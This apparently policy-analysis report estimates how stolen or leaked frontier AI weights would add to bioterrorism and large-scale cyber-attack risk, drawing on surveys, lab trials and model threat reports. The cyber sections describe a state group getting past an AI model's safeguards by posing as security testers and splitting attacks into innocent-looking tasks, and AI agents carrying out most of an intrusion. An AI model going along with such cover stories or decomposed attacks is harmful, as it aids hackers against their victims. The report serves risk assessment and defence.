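*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. A lone attacker here means one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic means more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

The report compares the risk in 2025 with the risk from a future AI system. That system would let an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees make a known virus in a laboratory, and would help them write an attack plan that experts consider satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the inputs that change once such a system exists. The last row is the product of the other rows.

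| Input | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with science or engineering degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Yearly attempts per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
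| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

(Righetti's summary labels the third input as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the report defines it as a success rate, and that reading fits the published results better.)

Together, the three groups are expected to carry out 0.0087 attacks a year without AI help and 0.069 with it. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.17% without AI help and 1.4% with it. The published figures are 0.15% and 1.0%. They come from simulations that draw each input from a range, which probably explains the difference.

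Biologists with PhDs account for about 70% of the expected attacks without AI help, but with it, people with ordinary science or engineering degrees account for 63%, because there are so many of them. Nearly half of the increase depends on assuming that more of the capable people other than PhD biologists would try. If AI improved their skills but not their motivation, the simple product would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%. Righetti rates the evidence on motivation as low because experts disagree, and adds that national security agencies may have private data.

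The risk also depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who spend a month on such a plan, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. An AI system would therefore add little to the risk unless it helped people succeed before most of them gave up.

Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 with it, an increase of 12,000. These are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no attack. An epidemic in this model kills about 2.5 million people, so 0.9 percentage points of added risk should mean about 22,500 more deaths a year, not 12,000. The simulations may again explain the difference.

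The uncertainty is much larger than that gap. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) reviewed the report and gave lower median estimates, in which AI help raises the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.6% and adds 6,000 deaths a year. A system that could also identify more dangerous viruses would raise Righetti's total to 50,000 deaths a year.

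The figures leave out organised groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, far more than the $10,000 to $100,000 that Righetti assumes for a lone attacker. A group like that could hire specialists and keep trying for years, so its gain from a leaked model might be closer to a small state's than to a lone attacker's.

### What protects against an attack once the weights are out

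For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus.

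The experts then considered two protections. The first was to keep the best models closed and stop users from getting past their safeguards. The second was a law requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. With both in place, their median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to where it started.

A leak removes the first protection but leaves the second, because DNA companies can check an order whatever model the customer used. With these checks in force, the annual risk after a leak should be between 0.4% and 1.25%. The leak would then add at most 0.85 percentage points, and less if the checks provide most of the protection. Without a law, some companies may not check orders, and the risk after a leak would be 1.25%. The checks therefore matter more if states steal models than if the weights stay secure.

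This upper limit applies only if the leaked model gives half of non-experts the skill, and no existing model has shown anything like that. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that for a more demanding scenario, which combined help with making the virus, getting DNA and planning an attack, the experts estimated 2.3% and the superforecasters 3%.

The survey also shows how hard it is to estimate risk from a test result. The median expert expected a yearly risk of 1.5% if an AI system matched a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most participants thought this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. A panel surveyed after o3 came out still put the yearly risk at 0.3%. Either that panel missed a real increase, or the written test was a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

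### Why an estimate for open release is much higher

In informal debate in 2025, one person estimated that openly releasing models able to help amateurs significantly would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping such models closed with good safeguards. A public leak would have much the same effect as an open release, so this estimate is more directly relevant than Righetti's. It is also less detailed, with no separate inputs for skill, motivation and success.

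The difference comes mainly from the assumed number of deaths per epidemic. The figure of 100,000 deaths a year is based on a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which would kill about 30 million people, so it requires an added chance of only 0.33 percentage points a year. Righetti's estimate of the added chance is higher, at about 0.9 percentage points. If each epidemic in that estimate killed 30 million people, there would be 270,000 extra deaths a year.

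A small chance of an extremely deadly event can dominate an average like this, and nobody knows how deadly a deliberate epidemic would be. The informal estimate also allows for one well-publicised attack inspiring others. Righetti's model leaves this out because it treats the number of attempts as fixed once the AI system exists.

The person who made the estimate thought the benefits of open release for AI safety research probably still outweighed the risk, so the figure was not meant as an argument for secrecy. They also thought strict checks on DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level, but not from models that can help experts invent new weapons.

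Both estimates assume that everyone has access to the model. If a leak reached 1,000 people chosen at random, Righetti's rates would imply almost no extra attacks. But the people who seek out a stolen model are not a random sample, and a private sale to one determined group could be more dangerous than the group's size suggests. The open-weight lag also limits the danger of a public leak here, because the leak adds less risk once open-weight models catch up.

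### What the trials found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks like those needed to make a virus, working with a harmless one. Half, chosen at random, could search the internet but not use AI. The rest could also use the best models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Because those filters were absent, the trial is closer to a thief's situation than to an ordinary customer's.

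Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with a success rate with AI anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. At the upper end, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. This increase is roughly the ten-point gain in Righetti's scenario, so the trial does not quite rule out such a gain, even for models from 2025.

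The trial showed some signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers monitored, and more of them kept human cells alive, which was one of the core tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five of the trial's tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

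We can apply this to Righetti's model as a rough check. If every group's laboratory success rose 1.4-fold and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.21%, or to 0.39% at the top of the range. The added risk from a mid-2025 AI model would then be 0.06 percentage points a year, or 0.24 at most, instead of 0.9. This assumes that help with separate tasks carries over to a complete attack, which nobody has shown.

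The trial may overstate what beginners could do alone, because they received a working laboratory and the materials, and did the tasks separately. It may also understate what AI can do for a determined user. About 40% of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work, and participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

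A post by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026) adds that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A leaked model could therefore become more dangerous after it got out. The post proposes new trials about twice a year, with developers tightening their safeguards if a trial finds a problem. It notes that this works only for releases a developer can reverse, so it would not work for a leak.

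The results surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 77 forecasters, whose median estimates of the success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Both estimates cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

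AI helps beginners much more with written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of the two accuracies.) *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear effect of previous experience, but they could test this on only one task, and few of their participants had much experience.

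Newer models have not yet had a comparable test. In November 2026 the developer Reflection published a study in which beginners used either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3 to write a plan, without any laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, but the sample was small and one participant's result was far from the rest. The study was also designed to compare the two models with each other, so it is weak evidence about how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

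The table lists the estimates. They are not independent, because Righetti also worked on the first survey and the laboratory trial.

| Source | Event | Chance a year before the change | Change | Chance a year after it | Type of number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | AI teaches laboratory skills and planning | 1.0% | One author's judgement |
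| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% | Same | 0.6% | Survey answer |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | AI lets half of non-experts make a known virus | 1.25% | Survey answer |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Same | 0.3% | Same, with closed models, safeguards and DNA checks | 0.4% | Survey answer |
| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak with over 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | Survey answer |
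| Informal estimate, 2025 | Pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | Not given | Open release of models that help amateurs | 0.33 points higher (implied) | One person's judgement |

For a model from mid-2025, the trial supports a figure near the low end. We have no laboratory results for the best models of late 2026, but an added chance of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year after a public leak is a reasonable working range. This range is a judgement based on the trial and Righetti's scenario, and it applies only while no equally capable model is freely available.

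### State programmes

States have built biological weapons without AI. Righetti cites estimates of about $30 million for South Africa's past programme, $80 million for Iraq's, $700 million for America's and $35 billion for the Soviet Union's. The most expensive cost over a thousand times as much as the cheapest, so state programmes can range from a few laboratories to an industry. A stolen model would probably help a small programme that can't recruit enough specialists more than a large one that already employs them.

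Several of the states most likely to steal a model may already have biological weapons programmes. In April 2024 the US State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, in violation of the treaty that bans them, and raised concerns about China and Iran. All four deny the accusations, and the public evidence is thin. If the assessments are right, a stolen model would add to a capability that Russia or North Korea already has.

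State-backed scientists already seem to find commercial models useful. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Anthropic caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology. Anthropic said it blocked the scientists because their work "could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The same research can serve medicine, so this does not prove that any of them worked on a weapon. But with a stolen copy of the model, these groups could have continued their work.

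Anthropic's tests with expert teams give some idea of how much a model could help. According to thezvi, teams had 16 hours to work on a research problem with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, or about 7.5 times as long, assuming eight-hour days. The estimate for results produced with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new or important an idea was.

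The speed-up also applies only to reading, analysis and planning. Suppose that these take up a fifth of a weapons programme's time and laboratory work takes the rest:

overall speed = 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2/7.5) ≈ 1.2

If a stolen model made work on a biological weapons programme one-fifth faster, the programme would finish in about five-sixths of the time. The one-fifth is an assumption, and a model that could tell researchers which experiments to skip would save much more time. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of AI help for experts, the people a state would employ.

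Anthropic's CB-2 threshold doesn't fill this gap. *AI and Biological Risk* quotes an older threshold, which covered models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". CB-2 previously covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this revision a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. A model could fall short of the new test and still save a state's scientists a lot of work. The decision on whether a model meets the threshold also depends heavily on trials with human experts, as MCNAIR notes in a review of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, and these trials are slow and involve few people.

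Even a state that gained a much better weapon might never use it. A contagious disease is hard to aim and could spread to the attacker's own population, which is why *AI and Biological Risk* says open use by a state is unlikely. A victim that traced the attack could also retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. The paper says some states may still develop new weapons as a deterrent. To deter its rivals, such a state would have to hint at what it had, and they might respond with programmes of their own.

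Accidents are a more plausible route to harm. In 1979 a release from a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 66 people in a nearby city. The agent did not spread from person to person, but one that did could cause far more deaths. If a programme has a yearly chance a of a serious accident, and the stolen model leads it to do m times as much dangerous work,

added yearly chance of an accident ≈ a × (m − 1)

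If a is 0.1% and m is 1.2, the theft would add 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk. Both values are invented. Such programmes are secret, so nobody outside them can estimate a, and m depends on whether the state uses the time it saves to do more work or to finish sooner.

No numerical estimate of the risk from a state's own use of a stolen model is defensible at present. The historical record contains no case of a state starting an epidemic with an engineered disease, and the figures for lone attackers can't be used instead, because they count people who lack what a state already has. But a state's own use probably adds less to the yearly risk of a deliberate epidemic than a public leak of the same model would. That could change with a model that passes CB-2, since the shortage of world-leading specialists limits states as well as individuals.

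## The added risk of large-scale cyber attacks after a theft

States routinely break into foreign computers, so the evidence on how a state would use a stolen model is much better for hacking than for biological weapons. It is still hard to separate what the model adds from what the state's hackers would have done without it.

### Espionage, disruption and worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) notes that a California law on frontier AI sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. The lower figure is more useful here because no known cyber attack has caused close to $100 billion in damage.

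Espionage rarely causes $1 billion in measurable damage. One US review estimated that the theft of government personnel records cost $760 million, more than any other incident it examined. Money is a poor measure of what a country loses to spies, so the number of victims is a better guide to the scale of an espionage campaign.

Disrupting infrastructure, such as a power grid, can do far more damage, but it takes a wide range of skills. A worm, which copies itself from one computer to the next without the attacker's help, depends more on a single skill. Halstead and Righetti think that two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, may have been the most expensive cyber attacks ever. They put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

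### What a stolen copy adds to an account

A state can already do a lot with a commercial account. In September 2025, the Chinese state-sponsored group GTG-1002 posed as security testers and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the group got into a handful of them.

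The operators chose the targets, and their control program split each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which would make each hacker five to ten times as productive.

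The model also made mistakes that slowed the group down. Its output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity, and over the next ten days it closed accounts and warned victims.

With a stolen copy, the group could have removed the model's tendency to refuse, so it would not have needed a cover story. Nobody could have cut off its access by closing its accounts, and it could have run as many copies as its hardware allowed.

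Secrecy may matter even more to an intelligence service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude to write phishing emails, run intrusions and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The company's evidence fits earlier reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, the group that read Microsoft managers' email. Anthropic could identify more than 20 targeted organisations, the malware and one operator's nickname. A service that ran a stolen model on its own machines would reveal none of this to an American company.

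Providers of hosted models don't always cut attackers off quickly. In a criminal case from the same report, someone used a stolen key to access Claude for about three weeks. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed.

How much a thief gains therefore depends on how well the developer prevents misuse of its best models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and the cyber cases it described all involved weaker models. It may have missed some misuse. But if its safeguards work as well as this suggests, a thief would gain abilities that no user account currently provides.

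### How well models can attack a network

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

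AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously finished Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that runs industrial machinery.

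With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 successes could be chance. But a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 96.3% chance of success at each step would mean finishing 30% of the time, and a 98.4% chance would mean finishing 60% of the time.

The same arithmetic shows why success in the simulation is poor evidence of success against a well-defended company. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If real defenders had a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step, the chance of getting through all 32 steps undetected would be about 19% (0.95^32), and the success rate would fall from 60% to 12%. An attacker who tried 20 such networks would still get through at least one more than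 90% of the time, so such defences protect a particular victim much better than a whole country.

Models have also improved too fast for some of the tests to measure. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time. AISI could not tell whether the faster progress was a new trend or a single jump.

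The doubling time of 4.7 months gives a rough idea of what a thief gains over someone using a free model. If the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a newly stolen model could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7)). That would help a team of state hackers, but much less than if they had no other model to use.

### What a worm could cost

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of making a destructive worm is finding an "elite exploit". This is code that takes control of a widely used type of computer over a network, with extensive privileges and without the victim clicking on anything. EternalBlue, the leaked NSA tool behind both worms of 2017, reportedly took the agency's analysts almost a year. Brokers now pay $1 million to $7 million for exploits of this quality.

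Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, until a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before encrypting files. Russia designed NotPetya mainly to hurt Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion, and scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's range from $85 billion to $193 billion. These estimates are for the computers and defences of the time, which have since improved.

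To estimate how much AI could add to the risk of large-scale cyber attacks, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked respondents to imagine a freely downloadable model, without safeguards, that let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The situation would be similar if a stolen model with that ability leaked to the public.

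The median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. In a separate calculation that counts only the first major attack, the model added about $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The survey's totals are high by historical standards. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $0.4 billion a year over the 26 years from 1998 to 2023. This leaves out earlier worms, whose costs nobody has measured reliably. The respondents must have expected costs of at least $2 billion a year even without better AI, presumably because they gave some weight to a disaster much worse than NotPetya. The survey also had just 21 respondents in the first round and 17 in the second, only four of them experts.

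The table uses Halstead and Righetti's own median estimates for different groups of attackers. The first column of figures is the chance that at least one attacker in the group would launch a destructive worm in a given year if able to. The next two are the chances that such attackers could develop an elite exploit and, if they had one, could build the rest of the worm. The last two columns are the products of these figures, first as estimated and then assuming a model supplies the exploit to everyone in the group.

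| Attackers | Willing | Can develop the exploit | Can build the rest | Yearly chance now | Yearly chance with exploits supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 0.1% | 8% | 0.007% | 7% |
| Criminal, terrorist and similar groups | 4% | 6% | 33% | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 4% | 33% | 100% | 1.3% | 4% |
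| China, Russia, the US and similar states | 3% | 95% | 100% | 2.9% | 3% |

The most capable states gain almost nothing in this calculation because they can already develop such exploits. The risk from states like North Korea and Iran rises by 2.7 percentage points, which at $10 billion per attack comes to $270 million a year. Across all five groups, the increase is about 12 points, or $1.2 billion a year, near the bottom of Halstead and Righetti's range. A model good enough to write elite exploits would probably also help with the rest of the worm, which could raise the yearly chance of an attack by hobbyists and lone professionals much further.

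The respondents disagreed most about willingness. The median expert gave a 57% chance that at least one state like North Korea or Iran would launch such a worm if it could. The median superforecaster gave 18%, and Halstead and Righetti gave 4%. If the experts are right, a theft by one of these states is far more dangerous than the table suggests.

### An attack on infrastructure, step by step

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover more kinds of attack. They model nine scenarios, from ransomware to a state disrupting infrastructure. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They build up the chance of success from the stages of an attack, which they take from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of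 hackers' methods.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk with little or no use of AI, then asked how each factor would change as models scored higher on two hacking tests. Nine experts made estimates for one scenario, discussed their differences and revised their answers. The estimates for the other scenarios came from language models playing the part of experts, which is a serious weakness. When the team compared the two sets of estimates, the language models predicted less added risk than the people did.

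In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available at the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so the example below uses invented inputs. It applies their structure to one state attacking another's infrastructure.

| Factor | Without the stolen model | With it |
|---|---|---|
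| Attackers | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts a year | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of reaching the control systems unnoticed | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of causing a disruption | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 10.8% |
| Damage per success | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected damage a year | $10 million | $65 million |

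Expected damage rises more than sixfold, although no single stage becomes much easier. Most of the increase comes from the extra attempts. Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about chances of success.

The number of attempts depends on a political decision as well as on skill. A state that can already attack a rival's power grid but chooses not to would make no attempts with or without the stolen model, so the model would add no expected damage. A leak could also increase the number of attackers, whereas a theft by a single state would not.

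### Deterrence, defence and war

A state that stole a model for its hacking ability would almost certainly use it for espionage, which other states largely tolerate. Halstead and Righetti give several reasons why it might avoid a destructive attack. Worms are hard to control, and Russia's NotPetya worm spread to many Russian companies. Russia has not released another since, even during its full-scale war in Ukraine. A destructive attack can also provoke retaliation, and bombs are often more effective.

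Money is also a weak motive for releasing a worm. WannaCry's payment system was so badly designed that its known accounts received only about $250,000, far less than North Korea stole in its targeted attack on the Bybit exchange. Better code would make a worm more profitable, but a stolen model would also make targeted thefts easier.

States also have reason to hold back because a worm exposes the exploit it uses. The software's maker can then fix the flaw, and the state loses a tool that its spies might have used for years. Russia and North Korea may have used EternalBlue partly because it had already leaked and would soon be useless. This restraint would weaken if a stolen model could easily produce new exploits, because the state could use some for destruction and keep others for spying. The table of attackers leaves out this effect because it treats willingness to attack as fixed.

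War would weaken the other restraints. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasts that put the yearly chance of war between the most capable cyber powers at 0.4% to 4%. They assume a 20% to 50% chance that such a war would include a destructive worm, so the yearly chance of a wartime worm is about 0.1% to 2%. The stolen model might add little to the chance of an attack in wartime but a lot to the damage, since thousands of agents could break into many networks at once. Assuming it added $10 billion to the damage from cyber attacks in a war between these powers, the expected cost would be $40 million to $400 million a year.

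A state could also prepare cyber attacks in peacetime, as US agencies think Volt Typhoon was doing. A stolen model could help such a group keep access to more networks for years, and the victims might see no damage until a war began.

Defenders can use the same models, but they need time to repair the flaws they find. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the median respondents thought that giving defenders a four-month head start would reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough. Microsoft released a fix for the EternalBlue flaw about two months before the WannaCry worm exploited it, but many computers were still vulnerable. A theft before release would let the state search for flaws before most defenders had the model.

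The survey also suggests that the loss of the developer's safeguards matters less when the thief is a state. Several respondents thought that skilled attackers could get around safeguards, which mainly hinder less skilled ones. GTG-1002's use of deception to get past a model's safeguards supports this view, although the newest models have much stronger safeguards.

A reasonable working estimate is that a state's own use of the stolen model adds 0.1 to 3 percentage points to the annual risk of a destructive attack costing at least $1 billion. The low end applies to China or Russia in peacetime, and the high end to North Korea. This range is a judgement based mainly on Halstead and Righetti's estimates for worms. The experts' answers on willingness would support a much higher figure for North Korea.

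### Who would gain most from a leak

A leak would strengthen individual professional hackers most. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests there are 10,000 to 100,000 of them, so at least one is probably willing to release a destructive worm, but almost none can develop an elite exploit. Between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack, individual hackers repeatedly released worms that infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines, sometimes apparently just to show their skill.

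The 2017 leak of the NSA's tools shows that exploits alone may not be enough for a large-scale attack. States made both of the destructive worms that followed. Within a month an unknown developer had also built EternalRocks, a worm that used seven of the leaked tools, but it did no deliberate damage and its maker soon shut it down. Lone hackers apparently struggled to build a destructive worm before most computers had been patched. Unlike a leaked exploit, an AI model could also help them build the worm.

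Criminal groups would probably gain more from ordinary theft and extortion than from worms. A worldwide worm attracts police attention, and its makers have to negotiate with thousands of small victims. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group who used Claude to break into a software company and extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another of their operations, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. According to CyberScoop, the same Anthropic report describes Chinese undergraduates running an "exploit foundry". None of these attacks is known to have cost $1 billion, but many more like them could together cost that much.

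For a public leak, the table gives an added chance of a destructive worm of about 12 percentage points a year, assuming that the model would supply exploits to every hacker. If it helped only a quarter of the individual professionals, as in the survey, the chance that at least one of those able to use it would be willing to try would fall from 85% to 38%. Multiplying 38% by the 8% chance of building the rest of the worm gives 3%. So a range of 3 to 12 points a year is reasonable for a model that meets the survey's standard, though it is at least as uncertain as Halstead and Righetti's estimates, on which it is based.

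The leaked model would add this much risk only while nobody could download an equally good one. The median expert expected AI to meet the survey's standard in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but both answered before Mythos Preview appeared. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos Preview, without safeguards, would meet that standard. GLM-5.3 has since almost matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, so some of the danger may already exist without any theft. With a six-month lag, anyone who receives a leaked model would also have an advantage for only three months on average, about as long as a hacker in the survey's scenario needs to develop one exploit.

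## Putting the parts together: a worked estimate

To combine the chances of theft, leakage and harm, an analyst needs to know which numbers to multiply and which to add. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give rules for this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, as part of a six-step method they tested on cyber attacks. They designed the method for the misuse of AI models, so it needs some changes before it can be applied to model theft.

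1. Choose a scenario by naming an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Here, a state copies the weights of a model from one of five leading US developers.
2. Break the scenario into quantities that people can estimate: attempts, success, leakage and harm.
3. Estimate the risk without AI. For a theft, the right baseline is a world in which the same attackers use commercial accounts and free models.
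4. Choose indicators that bear on each quantity. Murray and colleagues use test scores. For theft, better indicators are the developer's security level, the number of people who can read the weights and the open-weight lag.
5. Ask experts how each quantity changes with its indicator. Nobody has done this for theft, so the inputs below are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections.
6. Combine the answers into one estimate, with a range.

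Murray and colleagues combine steps and alternative routes as shown earlier for RAND's scores, but add a rule for attackers who must choose one route because using it could expose them. Suppose a network attack has a 20% chance of success and an insider with a hard drive has a 15% chance. An attacker who can try both has a 32% chance of success, but if limited to one try, the chance is at most 20%.

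### The chance of theft

The rates below are all judgements. They give the expected number of thefts a year from any of the five developers, with defences between SL2 and SL3.

| State | Low rate | Central rate | High rate | Yearly chance of theft (low, central, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1%, 5.8%, 26% |
| Russia | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.3%, 2.0%, 10% |
| North Korea | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1%, 1.0%, 5% |
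| Iran | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1%, 1.0%, 5% |
| Any of the four | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.5%, 9.5%, 39% |

The last row comes from adding the rates and converting the sum. In the central case,

1 − e^(−(0.06 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01)) = 1 − e^(−0.10) = 9.5%

The central total of 0.10 lies between the median (0.08) and the mean (0.17) estimated from the clean record of five developers, assuming a Jeffreys prior and perfect detection. It is lower than the 0.135 implied by the FAR.Labs vote, which was taken among people who had chosen to attend a security workshop. The low column suits someone who thinks that states will mostly wait, distil or download rather than steal a model. The high column is half the upper bound from the clean record.

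China's central rate could mean one serious operation every two years with a 12% chance of success, or one every five years with a 30% chance. The high column fits the view that China tries every year and succeeds 30% of the time. The estimate leaves out Israel and the Gulf states because there is so little evidence about them, but a rate of 0.01 for all of them together would raise the 9.5% only to 10.4%.

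### Deaths after a leak

Righetti's 12,000 added deaths a year assume that everyone has a model that can teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, so the calculation is about a future model, or a pessimistic view of current ones. Rounding the chance of theft to 10% and the chance of a leak to 10%, and allowing six months before open models catch up,

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.5 years × 12,000 deaths a year = 60 expected deaths

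This is the expected toll from one year's thefts. The summary on GovAI's website gives Righetti's result as about 10,000 deaths a year, which would lower the estimate from 60 to 50.

The calculation gives the leaked model a full six months without a free rival, as if the file leaked on the day the developer released the model. In practice, a leak may come later or too late to matter. If the state steals the model on release day and the yearly chance of a leak is constant,

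expected years of advantage ≈ ½ × yearly chance of a leak × lag²

The lag is squared because a longer lag leaves more time for a leak and also makes each leak matter for longer. With a 6% yearly chance of a leak and a lag of half a year, this gives the same 0.09 months as before, and the estimate of 60 deaths falls to 9. The lag would have to be about 15 months for the estimate to return to 60. Sixty is therefore too high for the lags measured in 2026, but reasonable if China's proposed restrictions slow the release of open models.

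The total leaves out state programmes. In this example, a theft adds 600 expected deaths through a leak (0.10 × 0.5 × 12,000). An epidemic in Righetti's model kills 2.5 million people, so the state's own use of the stolen model would add as many expected deaths as the leak if it raised the chance of one such epidemic by 0.024 percentage points. The invented example of a laboratory accident in an earlier section gave 0.02 points a year, so the missing term could easily be as large as the one included. Righetti also suggests treating the lone-attacker figures as a lower bound on total biological risk.

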